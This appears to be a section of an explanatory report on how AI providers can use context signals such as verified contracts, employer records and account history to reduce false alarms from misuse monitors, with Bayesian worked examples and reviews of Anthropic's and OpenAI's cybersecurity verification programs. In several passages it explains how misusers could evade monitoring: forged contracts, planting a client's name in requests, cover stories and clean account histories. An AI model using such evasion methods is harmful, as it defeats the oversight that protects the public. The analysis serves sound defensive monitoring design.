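Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, another older paper with a late online date, work out exactly when explaining away occurs. Let $b_{11}$ be the chance of a burst with both causes, $b_{10}$ with misuse alone, $b_{01}$ with the contract alone and $b_{00}$ with neither. If the two causes are independent beforehand, confirming the contract makes misuse less likely when

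$$b_{11}\,b_{00}<b_{10}\,b_{01}.$$

Here the left side is 0.00096 and the right side is 0.64, so the condition holds easily. It always holds when each cause has a separate chance of producing the effect.

The opposite can happen when the causes work together. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, smoke may come from a fire that needed both fuel and a spark, so after seeing smoke, finding fuel makes a spark more likely. An alarm for stolen client data could work the same way, because theft requires both intent to steal and access to the client's network, which a contract may provide. If the chance of that alarm is 50% with both misuse and a contract, 1% with either alone and 0.1% with neither, the left side is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so a contract should increase suspicion.

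An unobserved third cause can also reverse explaining away. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, construct a case in which two causes explain each other away if the third is known to be present or known to be absent, but make each other more likely if the third is equally likely to be either. They prove that this reversal cannot happen when every cause acts separately. In that case, explaining away also works when the provider has only indirect evidence of the effect, such as an alarm.

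The discount also depends on who applies it. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on problems with two possible causes of one effect. When the effect had occurred, the students rated one cause only about 10 percentage points less likely if the other was present than if it was absent. Earlier research had also found that people discount a cause too little when another is present. Most of the models discounted more than the students did. Irrelevant text weakened the discount in many of the models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

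The problems concerned weather, economics and sociology and gave no base rates, so they had no single correct answer. Still, the result suggests that a human reviewer might remain too suspicious of a penetration tester after confirming the contract, and that a language model might do the same when the contract is buried in a long file.

### Why a contract can fail the test and still be useful

The contract in this example is not conditionally independent of the burst. Among harmless accounts, 80% of those with a contract have a burst, compared with 0.1% of the others. The contract could clear most of the false alarms, because 89% of the harmless accounts with a burst have one. The formula for conditionally independent signals would wrongly imply that the contract is useless, because 1% of misusers and 1% of harmless users have one.

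Dependence helps here because the work that causes the false alarm also produces the contract. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are dependent, the second test's accuracy differs between people who tested positive on the first and people who tested negative. A provider should therefore measure how well a context signal performs on accounts with alarms, which may be very different from how well it performs across all customers.

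The errors still need to be independent after accounting for the kind of work. Among harmless penetration testers, those the monitor flags should be no more likely than the rest to have a missing or incorrect record of their contract. The same should be true among misusers who claim to be penetration testers. A record kept by the client could meet this standard, but one the provider infers from the user's requests probably would not, because unusual wording could cause both the alarm and the error in the record.

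### Three assumptions about the contract

The calculation assumes that the contract is real, but misusers have a strong reason to fake one. If 200 of the 990 misusers without a contract passed off a forgery, about 160 of them would have a burst. The probability of misuse for an account with a burst and an apparently confirmed contract would then rise from 0.12% to 2.1%. Even a genuine contract may have expired, or someone may have stolen the signer's account.

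The contract must also cover the work that raised the alarm. Permission to test one company's website does not cover an attack on another company or a series of questions about pathogens. But the provider has to check this against the transcript, and an attacker who knows the client's name can put it in every request. The contract's existence may therefore be independent evidence, but the judgement that it covers these requests is only partly independent.

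The last assumption is that having a contract does not make misuse more likely. It could, because penetration testers have the skills, the tools and sometimes access to other people's networks, but it could also make misuse less likely, since a tester whose client knows their name has more to lose. The discount can still be justified if this assumption is moderately wrong. If contract holders were three times as likely to misuse the model, the probability after a burst would be 0.36%, still far below 8.2%. A larger concern is that the discount could attract misusers to the vouched group, so that a rate measured before the discount existed no longer holds.

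### Comparing possible context signals

The provider can ask of any proposed signal what it has in common with the alarm and who is able to change it.

| Signal | What it shares with the alarm | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model on the same transcript | All of its evidence | The user, by choice of words |
| The user's statement of purpose | The transcript, if the user makes it there | The user |
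| A long clean account history | The monitor's earlier decisions | A patient user, or a buyer or thief of an old account |
| Similarity to past false alarms | The details of the alarm | Analysts, and users who can imitate a harmless case |
| Comparison with users in the same job | The monitor's scores | Whoever assigns the job, and the other users in the group |
| An employer's record of authorised work | Little, if it predates the alarm | The employer |

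A second language model may flag something the first one missed, which makes it useful for quality control. But it adds no information about the user beyond the transcript, so it is not a context signal. A cover story that fools one model may fool the other too.

A statement of purpose has the same weakness when it is part of the transcript. Collecting it on a sign-up form makes it separate evidence, but not better evidence if misusers can make the same claim just as easily. If 90% of defenders and 90% of attackers say they have authorisation, the claim does not help distinguish them, even if it is fully independent of the monitor. Campbell and colleagues found that such claims did not offset the effect of attack-like words on refusals. The statement is mainly useful because it may name an employer or client whom the provider can contact.

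A "clean" history usually means that the same monitor has not raised an alarm before, so it is less objective than it seems. Suppose again that each of a malware analyst's legitimate requests has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent, the analyst has a 0.7% chance of making 500 requests without an alarm. Suppose a misuser also makes 500 requests, three of them harmful. If each harmful request has a 50% chance of detection and each of the rest has the ordinary 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the misuser has a 12% chance of a clean record, about 18 times the analyst's chance.

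Using the monitor's own history of a user to suppress alarms would favour the wrong person. The account's age and payment record avoid this problem because they come from outside the monitor, but they reveal little about what the user is doing now.

Similarity to past false alarms is already part of commercial security software. Splunk's *Reduce False Alerts* describes a False Positive Suppression Model for a product that looks for unusual behaviour by users and devices:

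1. An analyst investigates an alert and tags it as a false positive.
2. The software turns each alert into text, including the user or device ID, the detection rule, the measured values and a description.
3. The software computes an embedding of each text and uses it to compare alerts.
4. Once a day, the software tags new alerts that are similar enough to one the analyst tagged. The default similarity threshold is 0.99.

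Splunk demonstrated the model on 215 artificial alerts, including 49 for suspicious network connections. After an analyst tagged one of those 49 on the first day, the model marked 37 as false positives. This would save a lot of work if the analyst's tag was correct, but otherwise the model would repeat the mistake dozens of times. Splunk treated all 49 as false alerts, so the demonstration could not show how often the model would dismiss a real attack.

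The 0.99 threshold refers to how similar two alerts are, not to the probability that the new one is false. A phishing drill and a phishing attack could easily be similar enough to pass it. The analyst's original decision may rest on outside evidence, such as a call to the employer, but the software extends that decision to new alerts by comparing details from the alerts themselves.

Splunk's software limits the damage by tagging the alerts and leaving them visible, so an analyst can still find a real attack among them. But it does not learn when someone removes a tag, so users have to undo related mistakes by hand. Another Splunk product lets customers suppress an alert if a similar one was a false positive within a set period. The time limit stops an old decision from applying forever.

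Comparing users with others in the same job corrects for both the subject and the volume of their work. If malware analysts average 50 alarms, an analyst with 50 is no longer unusual, but neither is an attacker in the same group with 50. The provider can learn from the comparison how many alarms are normal for the job, but not whether a particular person is doing that job honestly.

If an employer confirms a user's job title, the provider learns something new. But if software infers the title from the user's requests, someone can get grouped with malware analysts by asking about malware. Several misusers in a small group can also raise the group's average, which makes each of them look normal.

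An employer's record of authorised work comes closest to a fully independent signal. It can list the tester, the client, the systems and the dates, and someone other than the user can write it before the user's first request. Its errors are likely to come from clerical mistakes or fraud, which have little to do with how a monitor interprets a word like "payload".

However, if the provider contacts the employer only after an alarm, a manager may approve the work retroactively to restore a colleague's access, and the record then depends on the alarm it is supposed to check. The employer also needs to be separate from the user. In a one-person company they are the same, so unless a client confirms the work, the record is only a more formal version of the user's own statement of purpose.

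## How a context signal discounts an alarm

A confirmed contract makes it less likely that a flagged penetration tester is misusing the model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the drop. What the provider should then do with the alarm depends on how harmful missed misuse is compared with false alarms.

### Odds after both signals

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of misuse divided by the probability of no misuse. With $A$ for an alarm, $V$ for vouched, $M$ for misuse and $H$ for harmless, Bayes' rule gives

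$$P(M\mid A,V)=\frac{P(M)\,P(A\mid M)\,P(V\mid A,M)}{P(A,V)}.$$

The formula for $H$ has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P(M\mid A,V)}{P(H\mid A,V)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid H)}\times\frac{P(V\mid A,M)}{P(V\mid A,H)}.$$

The prior odds on the right come from the base rate. The other two factors are likelihood ratios, each of which divides how often misusers produce the evidence by how often harmless users do. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of misuse, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The context signal's ratio is calculated using only accounts that already have an alarm.

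To continue the made-up example, suppose the context signal marks 90% of heavy legitimate users, 10% of other harmless users and 5% of misusers as legitimate. Within each group, the signal is independent of the alarm. The alarms then divide as follows.

| Accounts with an alarm | Vouched | Not vouched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy legitimate users | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Other harmless users | 98 | 882 | 980 |
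| Misusers | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All | 1,902 | 1,158 | 3,060 |

The prior odds that an account belongs to a misuser are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is about 268 times as likely for a misuser as for a harmless user, so it raises the odds to 80 to 2,980, or about 1 to 37. Among accounts with an alarm, 5% of misusers and 63.7% of harmless users are vouched. A vouched status therefore multiplies the odds by 0.079, lowering them to 4 to 1,898, or about 1 to 475. The other 95% of misusers and 36.3% of harmless users are unvouched, which multiplies the odds by 2.6, raising them to 76 to 1,082, or about 1 to 14.

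Heavy users are more likely both to set off the monitor and to be vouched, so the two signals are not conditionally independent. Only 11.6% of all harmless users are vouched, compared with 63.7% of harmless users with an alarm. If the signals were conditionally independent, the last factor would simplify to $P(V\mid M)/P(V\mid H)$, and the provider could estimate $P(V\mid H)$ from all its customers without investigating alarms first. Using that shortcut here would fail, as it did for the contract. It would put the odds of misuse for a vouched alarm at 1 to 86, making the alarm look more than five times as suspicious as it is.

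The provider can correct this by weighting each group by its share of the false alarms. Heavy users account for 67% of them and everyone else for 33%, so the share of false alarms vouched for is $0.67\times 90\%+0.33\times 10\%$, or about 64%. Dependence can instead shrink the discount if records tend to be missing for the same people the monitor flags by mistake.

### Four rules for vouched accounts

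The simplest rule is to cancel every alarm from a vouched account:

```
if score >= threshold and not vouched:
    raise alarm
```

In the example, the rule removes 1,898 false alarms and 4 true ones. Precision rises from 2.6% to 6.6%, and recall falls from 80% to 76%. The false positive rate drops from 10% to 1% for heavy users and barely changes for other harmless users. If the provider already has the context on file, the rule adds no delay.

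Its weakness is that it ignores how strong the alarm is. A vouched account with the highest possible score gets the same treatment as one that barely reached the threshold. A discount on the log-odds avoids this. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the provider can subtract a fixed amount $d$ for vouched accounts and raise an alarm if

$$\ell(s)-d\,v\ge \ell^*.$$

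Here $\ell(s)$ is the log-odds of misuse at suspicion score $s$, $v$ is 1 for a vouched account and 0 for any other, and $\ell^*$ is the cutoff. The correct discount is the negative logarithm of the context signal's likelihood ratio. In the example, the discount is 1.1 with base-10 logarithms.

The effect depends on how scores are distributed. Suppose 50% of misusers with an alarm and 10% of harmless users with an alarm have a high score, whether or not they are vouched. The provider sets the cutoff at odds of 1 to 100, a log-odds of −2. The discount lowers a high-scoring alarm from −0.87 to −1.98, just above the cutoff. It lowers a low-scoring alarm from −1.83 to −2.93, so the provider drops it. Of the vouched alarms, 2 true ones and 190 false ones remain.

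To use this rule, the provider has to convert scores into odds. That is difficult with few confirmed misuse cases, and a language model's rating from 1 to 10 is not a probability. It can instead raise the threshold $t$ for vouched accounts by some amount $\delta$, and raise an alarm if

$$s\ge t+\delta v.$$

This gives the same results as subtracting from the log-odds when the odds rise steadily with the score, the discount is the same for every alarm, and $\delta$ is the right size. Subtracting from the log-odds is more flexible because the provider can set a larger discount for alarms that the context explains well, such as a malware alarm for a malware analyst, and none for alarms it does not explain. The provider can also add up discounts from several context signals if the signals' errors are independent.

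A higher threshold may delay some alarms as well as remove others, because a misuser with a favorable context signal can get further into a conversation before the score reaches the threshold.

Providers already adjust thresholds for everyone. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block to be more certain of catching harmful ones, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A separate threshold for vouched accounts would narrow the margin only for those accounts. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a graded version, in which the refusal policy depends on the user's level of verification, from basic registration to a full identity check.

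Narrowing the margin for everyone can lose many true alarms. In the example, it would leave 298 false alarms but only 40 true ones. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in tests of SurfaceRisk, a baseline detector for unsafe conversations. With its threshold high enough to flag only 4.9% of benign conversations, it caught only 18.1% of unsafe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 84.4% of the benign conversations that share much of their wording with attacks, compared with 24.8% of another benign set. People whose work sounds like an attack would therefore benefit most from a higher threshold, but a threshold high enough to help them would miss most of the misuse.

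The last rule keeps every alarm but sends vouched ones to slower review:

```
if score >= threshold:
    if vouched: add to slow queue, leave access unchanged
    else:       add to fast queue, restrict access
```

The table compares the rules in the made-up example.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 80 | 2,980 | 2.6% | 80% |
| Cancel vouched alarms | 76 | 1,082 | 6.6% | 76% |
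| Discount or higher threshold for vouched accounts | 78 | 1,272 | 5.8% | 78% |
| Higher threshold for everyone | 40 | 298 | 11.8% | 40% |
| Slower review for vouched accounts | 80 | 2,980 | 2.6% | 80% |

Slower review leaves these figures unchanged but affects how long each alarm waits. Suppose all 3,060 alarms arrive at once, each takes 15 minutes to check, and ten reviewers work eight hours a day. In random order, the average alarm waits 4.8 days. If reviewers start with the unvouched alarms, those wait 1.8 days on average and the vouched ones wait 6.6 days. The average wait for the 80 real cases falls to about two days, although four of them wait much longer than before. If new alarms keep arriving faster than reviewers can clear them, reviewers may never reach the slow queue, which would in effect cancel the vouched alarms.

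The social media company Meta runs a slow queue called cross-check, which gives posts by listed users extra review before removal. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* presents it as a balance between removing violations quickly and avoiding mistaken removals. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, objected that posts already found to break the rules stayed fully accessible during this review. Meta told the Board that a decision could take more than five days on average.

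With an AI agent, even an hour may be too long to wait for review. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carries out the attacker's overall goal. The median window in their benchmark was 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injections. Slow review can still support a decision to ban an account or uncover a pattern over several weeks, but it cannot stop an attack that takes a few minutes. To stop one that fast, the provider needs an automatic check that still applies to vouched accounts.

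OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some safeguards in place for approved security professionals. OpenAI tells approved customers that its other safeguards and policy controls still apply. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. The published descriptions do not specify whether the companies use a discount, a higher threshold or a separate classifier.

### Accounts without a context signal

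In the example, lacking a context signal multiplies the odds of misuse by 2.6. If the provider therefore flagged every account without a signal more readily, it would wrongly suspect most of these people.

Among accounts with an alarm, let $u_M$ and $u_H$ be the shares of misusers and harmless users who are vouched. The likelihood ratio for being unvouched is

$$\frac{1-u_M}{1-u_H}\le\frac{1}{1-u_H}.$$

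When few harmless users can obtain the signal, $u_H$ is small and the ratio cannot be much above 1, so the signal's absence is only weak evidence of misuse. If 2% of harmless users with an alarm have the signal, the ratio is at most 1.02, even if no misuser ever has it.

The ratio reaches 2.6 in the example because nearly all the heavy users are vouched, and they account for most of the false alarms. If misusers who resemble heavy users are vouched 5% of the time, as other misusers are, the ratio within that group is 9.5. It is only 1.06 for everyone else, who make up 882 of the 1,082 harmless people with an unvouched alarm. A hobbyist who is not allowed to apply would be unvouched whether honest or not, so their ratio is exactly 1. Ineligible people might misuse the model more often than others, but the provider would need separate evidence of that.

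People can lack approval for trivial reasons. OpenAI says individuals can lose approval under Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity users, if they turn off a security setting or have no qualifying hardware key on their account. Independent researchers who apply to Anthropic as individuals can get only the "Defense" level of access. The Oversight Board found a similar problem with cross-check, where journalists and civil society groups had a less clear path onto the list than business partners and government leaders.

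The provider can avoid this error by recording three outcomes instead of two: the context supports the work, contradicts it or is unknown. An employer's statement that it never authorised the work is a contradiction and should raise suspicion. If nobody has asked the employer, or the user has no employer, the context is unknown and the monitor should use its ordinary threshold.

Older security tools that check alarms against further evidence make the same distinction. *Alert Verification* (Kruegel and Robertson, 2004) describes a tool for intrusion detection, which looks for attacks on computer networks. The tool labels an attack successful, unsuccessful or, when it has no way to check, "undetermined". *ATLANTIDES* (Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle, 2007) describes a system that checks an alert against the server's reply. If no reply arrives, the system passes the alert on as it would have without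 the check.

After the provider cancels the vouched alarms, about one in 15 of those remaining is real, compared with one in 38 before. Reviewers can reasonably treat this shorter queue with more urgency. But if they also treat a person's lack of approval as a reason for suspicion, they count that fact twice.

### What a missed case costs

Suppose a missed case of misuse is $C$ times as bad as a false alarm. An alarm is then worth keeping when its odds of misuse are greater than $1/C$. In the example, an unvouched alarm is worth keeping if $C$ is above about 14, and a vouched one if $C$ is above about 475.

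The table adds the false alarms to the cost of the missed cases, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Rule | Missed cases | Total if a miss costs 100 | Total if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 20 | 4,980 | 22,980 |
| Cancel vouched alarms | 24 | 3,482 | 25,082 |
| Higher threshold for vouched accounts | 22 | 3,472 | 23,272 |
| Higher threshold for everyone | 60 | 6,298 | 60,298 |

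If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, cancelling the vouched alarms lowers the total harm by 30%. If it is as bad as 1,000, cancelling them raises the total by 9%, and the provider should keep every alarm. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 false alarms take 250 hours to review. A provider might find that excessive for catching one more spammer but worthwhile for stopping someone working on a biological weapon, so it could cancel vouched alarms for spam and keep them for biological weapons.

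Slower review is harder to evaluate because misusers can do harm while their alarms wait. Suppose the reviewer's time and the interruption to the user each account for half the burden of a false alarm. Leaving the 1,898 harmless vouched users undisturbed then avoids the equivalent of 949 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, slower review is better than no suppression as long as the wait adds, on average, less than about 24% of the harm of a miss for each of the four misusers in the slow queue. If someone can complete the harm in an afternoon, the wait could be as bad as missing the case entirely.

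The choice also depends on the base rate, which the provider can only estimate. If there were 1,000 misusers instead of 100 and every other rate stayed the same, the vouched alarms would include 40 misusers. The break-even point would fall from about 475 to about 47, and cancelling those alarms would be a mistake even if a miss cost only 100.

A single figure for the cost of a miss can mislead, as fraud detection shows. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues tested a new classifier for the Spanish bank BBVA on 1.852 million card transactions. They first set it to catch at least 89% of frauds, then reset it to give more weight to large transactions.

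| System | False positives | Missed frauds | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New classifier, first setting | 53,592 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New classifier, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The first setting raised the total cost by half, even though it removed 81% of the false positives and missed only 506 more frauds, because the average missed fraud grew from €26 to €122. The second setting kept more false positives but cost far less because it caught the expensive frauds. A provider that counts only how many misuse cases it misses could likewise choose the worse setting if the few misusers who were vouched for are the most dangerous.

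The costs for BBVA also leave out most of the harm to customers. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the wrongly declined sales would never go through on the card, and they counted only the bank's lost 1.75% fee on those sales. They did not include the customer's embarrassment or the merchant's lost sale. An AI provider that counts only its reviewers' time would similarly understate the harm a false alarm does to the user.

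Some providers may find it easier to set a budget for false alarms, as Pramod and colleagues did, than to put a value on catching a misuser. Under such a budget, cancelling alarms on vouched accounts means reviewers no longer spend time on 1,898 false ones. The provider could lower the threshold for unvouched accounts and use that time to review the extra alarms. If this caught more than four of the 20 misusers the provider had been missing, suppression would increase recall overall. The extra false alarms would all fall on people who are not vouched for, including those who have no way to be.

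### Measured results

No published study appears to have measured how many false alarms a context signal removes in live AI traffic, or how much misuse it causes monitors to miss. The monitors in the Oxford benchmark, for example, receive no outside information about the user. The available measurements come from other fields.

Network security has the longest record with this method. The tool described by Kruegel and Robertson adds a second step to Snort, a program that compares network traffic with known attack patterns:

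1. Snort raises an alert and identifies the vulnerability that the attack targets.
2. The tool looks for a script that tests for that vulnerability and runs it against the targeted computer.
3. If the computer is not vulnerable, the tool marks the attack as unsuccessful, and the operator can suppress the alert or lower its priority.

The Code Red worm can only infect Microsoft's web server, so an alert about Code Red on a Linux machine needs no urgent response. In a laboratory test, Snort alone raised 6,659 alerts. Adding verification left only the 24 alerts for attacks that could succeed. The researchers then exposed two decoy computers to the internet for 14 days. The verification tool marked 161,166 of 164,415 alerts (about 98%) on the Linux machine and 78,785 of 79,198 (about 99%) on the Windows machine as unsuccessful. The researchers checked these by hand and found no successful attacks.

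These percentages are much higher than one should expect from a misuse monitor. Most of the suppressed alerts were for real attacks that failed, and an AI provider would usually want to know about someone who tried and failed to get help with malware. The decoys also had few legitimate users, if any, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method protects honest people.

Kruegel and Robertson identify one case in which verification makes security worse, where Snort correctly detects an attack but the script wrongly reports that the target is safe. They considered this unlikely because the script launches a basic version of the same attack. The risk is probably higher for a misuse monitor, since confirming a user's employer does not test whether the request is harmful.

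The ATLANTIDES system checks server replies on the assumption that a successful attack usually changes them. When a detector flags incoming traffic, the system holds the alert for up to 60 seconds and looks for anything unusual in the reply. If the reply is normal, it discards the alert. On traffic from a busy university web server, this reduced false positives by 54%, from 1,683 to 774, without losing any of the 33 attacks the detector had found. The same program, POSEIDON, examined both the incoming traffic and the replies, and its second check was useful because it used different evidence.

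Bolzoni and colleagues also tested the system on a public dataset from 1999, with both Snort and POSEIDON. The system lost no detections on any type of traffic, but the number of false positives it removed varied greatly.

| Traffic | Detector | False positives alone | With reply check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Snort | 599 | 5 |
| File transfer (FTP) | Snort | 875 | 317 |
| Remote login (Telnet) | Snort | 391 | 6 |
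| Web | POSEIDON | 15 | 0 |
| File transfer (FTP) | POSEIDON | 3,303 | 373 |
| Remote login (Telnet) | POSEIDON | 63,776 | 56,885 |
| Email (SMTP) | POSEIDON | 6,476 | 2,797 |

The system did poorly with POSEIDON on Telnet, removing only 11% of the false positives. The researchers attribute this to the hundreds of different commands a Telnet user can issue, which make it hard to define a normal reply. An AI provider may have similar trouble with independent researchers, whose legitimate work follows no standard pattern.

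Both studies are too small to rule out a modest loss of real attacks. If verification suppressed 5% of them, as in the made-up example, a test with 33 attacks would have an 18% chance of losing none, and a test with 24 would have a 29% chance. A provider would need several hundred confirmed misuse cases to measure such a loss with much precision.

Two other studies of intrusion detection tested context in simulations. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), an AI assistant suggested relevant context to simulated security analysts. On one dataset, the analysts' false positives fell by 35 to 80%, and they correctly identified some attacks they had first misclassified. *A Question of Context* (2019) reports significantly fewer false positives when a detector for industrial networks takes context into account. However, its simulated network was simplified, and factories are more predictable than people using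 a chatbot.

A second check has produced even larger reductions in software engineering. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested ways to filter warnings from tools that search code for bugs. The best method, which combined a language model with further analysis of the code, removed 94 to 98% of false positives and kept recall high. Developers typically need 10 to 20 minutes to inspect a warning by hand, so this saves considerable time. But the method uses the code itself to determine whether a bug is real, and a transcript of a phishing drill may not show whether the phishing is real. Programmers also rarely write bugs to fool the filter, whereas people misusing an AI may try to deceive the monitor.

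These systems filter alarms after a detector has raised them. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, notes that a designer can also feed context into the detector itself. The BBVA classifier does this by combining details of a transaction with the card's history, such as its average purchase and the usual time between purchases.

The comparison with BBVA's existing system combines the effects of that history and a new model. To separate them, Wedge and colleagues also trained the same kind of model without the history. With both versions weighted by amount, adding the history cut false positives by 38%, from 214,705 to 133,254, while missed frauds rose from 4,607 to 4,729. This is less than the 54% reduction relative to BBVA's system, but it is a better estimate of what the context contributed. All the test transactions came from cards that had at least one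 fraud, so the figures may not apply to ordinary cardholders.

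## Verified identity and authorisation as context signals

OpenAI and Anthropic vet people who work in cybersecurity and relax some safeguards for those they approve. Anthropic has also begun sending certain alarms to the customer's security staff, who may know whether the work is legitimate. How much these programmes could reduce false alarms depends on what the provider checks and what changes after approval.

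### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Until October 2026 there was only one.

| Tier | Examples of the work it covers | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
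| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and business registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. For Defense Access, organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, they must also attest to several more controls, including background checks on staff.

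For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does this work professionally. A penetration testing firm can qualify with a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, describe its testing publicly and have at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted document from the past year, such as a statement of work, test report or client reference.

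A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack its systems with permission, must provide proof of the company's security programme and evidence of its own skills or past work. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A registry is the better context signal because the applicant does not control it.

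Approved users get lighter cybersecurity safeguards on certain models. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent, and its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay the same. In a message to one approved user, Anthropic (2026) says it will also keep blocking ransomware development whatever the user's status. According to the same message, users who suspect a false positive first check that they are using the approved organisation and that the work is within the scope of their approval, then submit the details for Anthropic's team to review.

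By default, approval covers only security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, so even a penetration testing firm needs a second approval before it can use the access for clients. Anthropic can remove a company that serves customers without this second approval. It can also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. In the API console, a company that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

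### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity verification. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and similar work, and only organisations can apply for it.

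What each tier changes depends on the model, as this selection from OpenAI shows.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
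| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A more capable model warrants stronger evidence before its safeguards are relaxed, because an undetected misuser could do more harm with it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users, so part of the gap may be temporary.

Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, turn on extra account security and register a physical security key. They also verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this includes a government ID check and a know-your-customer check of the kind banks use. OpenAI may ask organisations about their cybersecurity capabilities and the work they want to do, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

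Reduced refusals are off by default. An organisation's owner first enables them for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app Codex, the user then turns them on before making a request. This keeps the exception narrow, because the standard safeguards still apply when an approved engineer leaves the setting off for ordinary coding.

OpenAI's systems may still block, slow or reroute an approved user's request, and the model itself may decline to help. OpenAI lists ambiguity as one possible reason, so a defender who explains a legitimate request poorly may not get an answer.

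Someone who loses individual approval because of a change in account security must verify their identity again and reapply, even if they reverse the change. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

After correcting a technical problem in its own verification process, OpenAI also withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked the users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. If OpenAI had been giving less weight to alarms from Blue-approved users, it would have started giving these users' alarms full weight again, although nothing about their work had changed. A monitor should treat their context as unknown, since an administrative error is not evidence of misuse.

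### Identity, occupation and authorisation

A penetration tester at an approved firm might test a client's payment system under a signed contract in the morning, then probe a former employer's network without permission that afternoon. Her passport, certifications and account would be the same both times. Only a record of which systems she may test, and when, would show that the first test was authorised and the second was not.

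| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport, selfie or business registration | Who the person or organisation is | What they do |
| Certification, accreditation or published research | That they have the skills or do the work | Whether this request is part of that work |
| Contract naming the systems, testers and dates | That someone permitted this task | Whether the requests stay within it |

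Verified identity explains very little about an alarm, because honest analysts and criminals can both pass identity checks. The checks are useful mainly because they make people accountable. Someone who has shown a passport has more to lose and will find it harder to return under another name after a ban. Monitoring by account is limited when a provider cannot link one person's accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that stronger identity checks lessen this problem but also reduce access and privacy.

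Proof of occupation is more informative than proof of identity because it explains why someone keeps asking about malware. The fewer misusers who hold the same credentials, the more it lowers the odds of misuse. But the tester's credentials are the same in the morning and the afternoon, so they cannot show which of her alarms is real.

Authorisation is directly relevant to whether an alert is a false positive, because permission distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in. OpenAI's policy likewise defines cyber abuse to include "dual-use" activity with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. However, its published checks mostly concern identity, account security and the general kind of work. Users are responsible for staying within systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

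Anthropic comes somewhat closer by having in-house and government red teams confirm that each test is authorised in advance. But the teams give this assurance about how they work when they apply, and Anthropic's published requirements don't ask for the targets and dates of each later test. A smaller firm's statement of work is a genuine authorisation, but it covers an earlier job and may omit the client's name, so a monitor could not match it to a new request.

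There are practical reasons for stopping there. A busy firm may start new tests every week, its contracts may forbid it to name clients, and the provider would have to compare each flagged request with the right document. The customer could instead keep the records and check them when it receives an alarm. This would reveal less to the provider, but it would work only if the customer receives the alarm and answers honestly.

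### Relaxed refusals and account-level alarms

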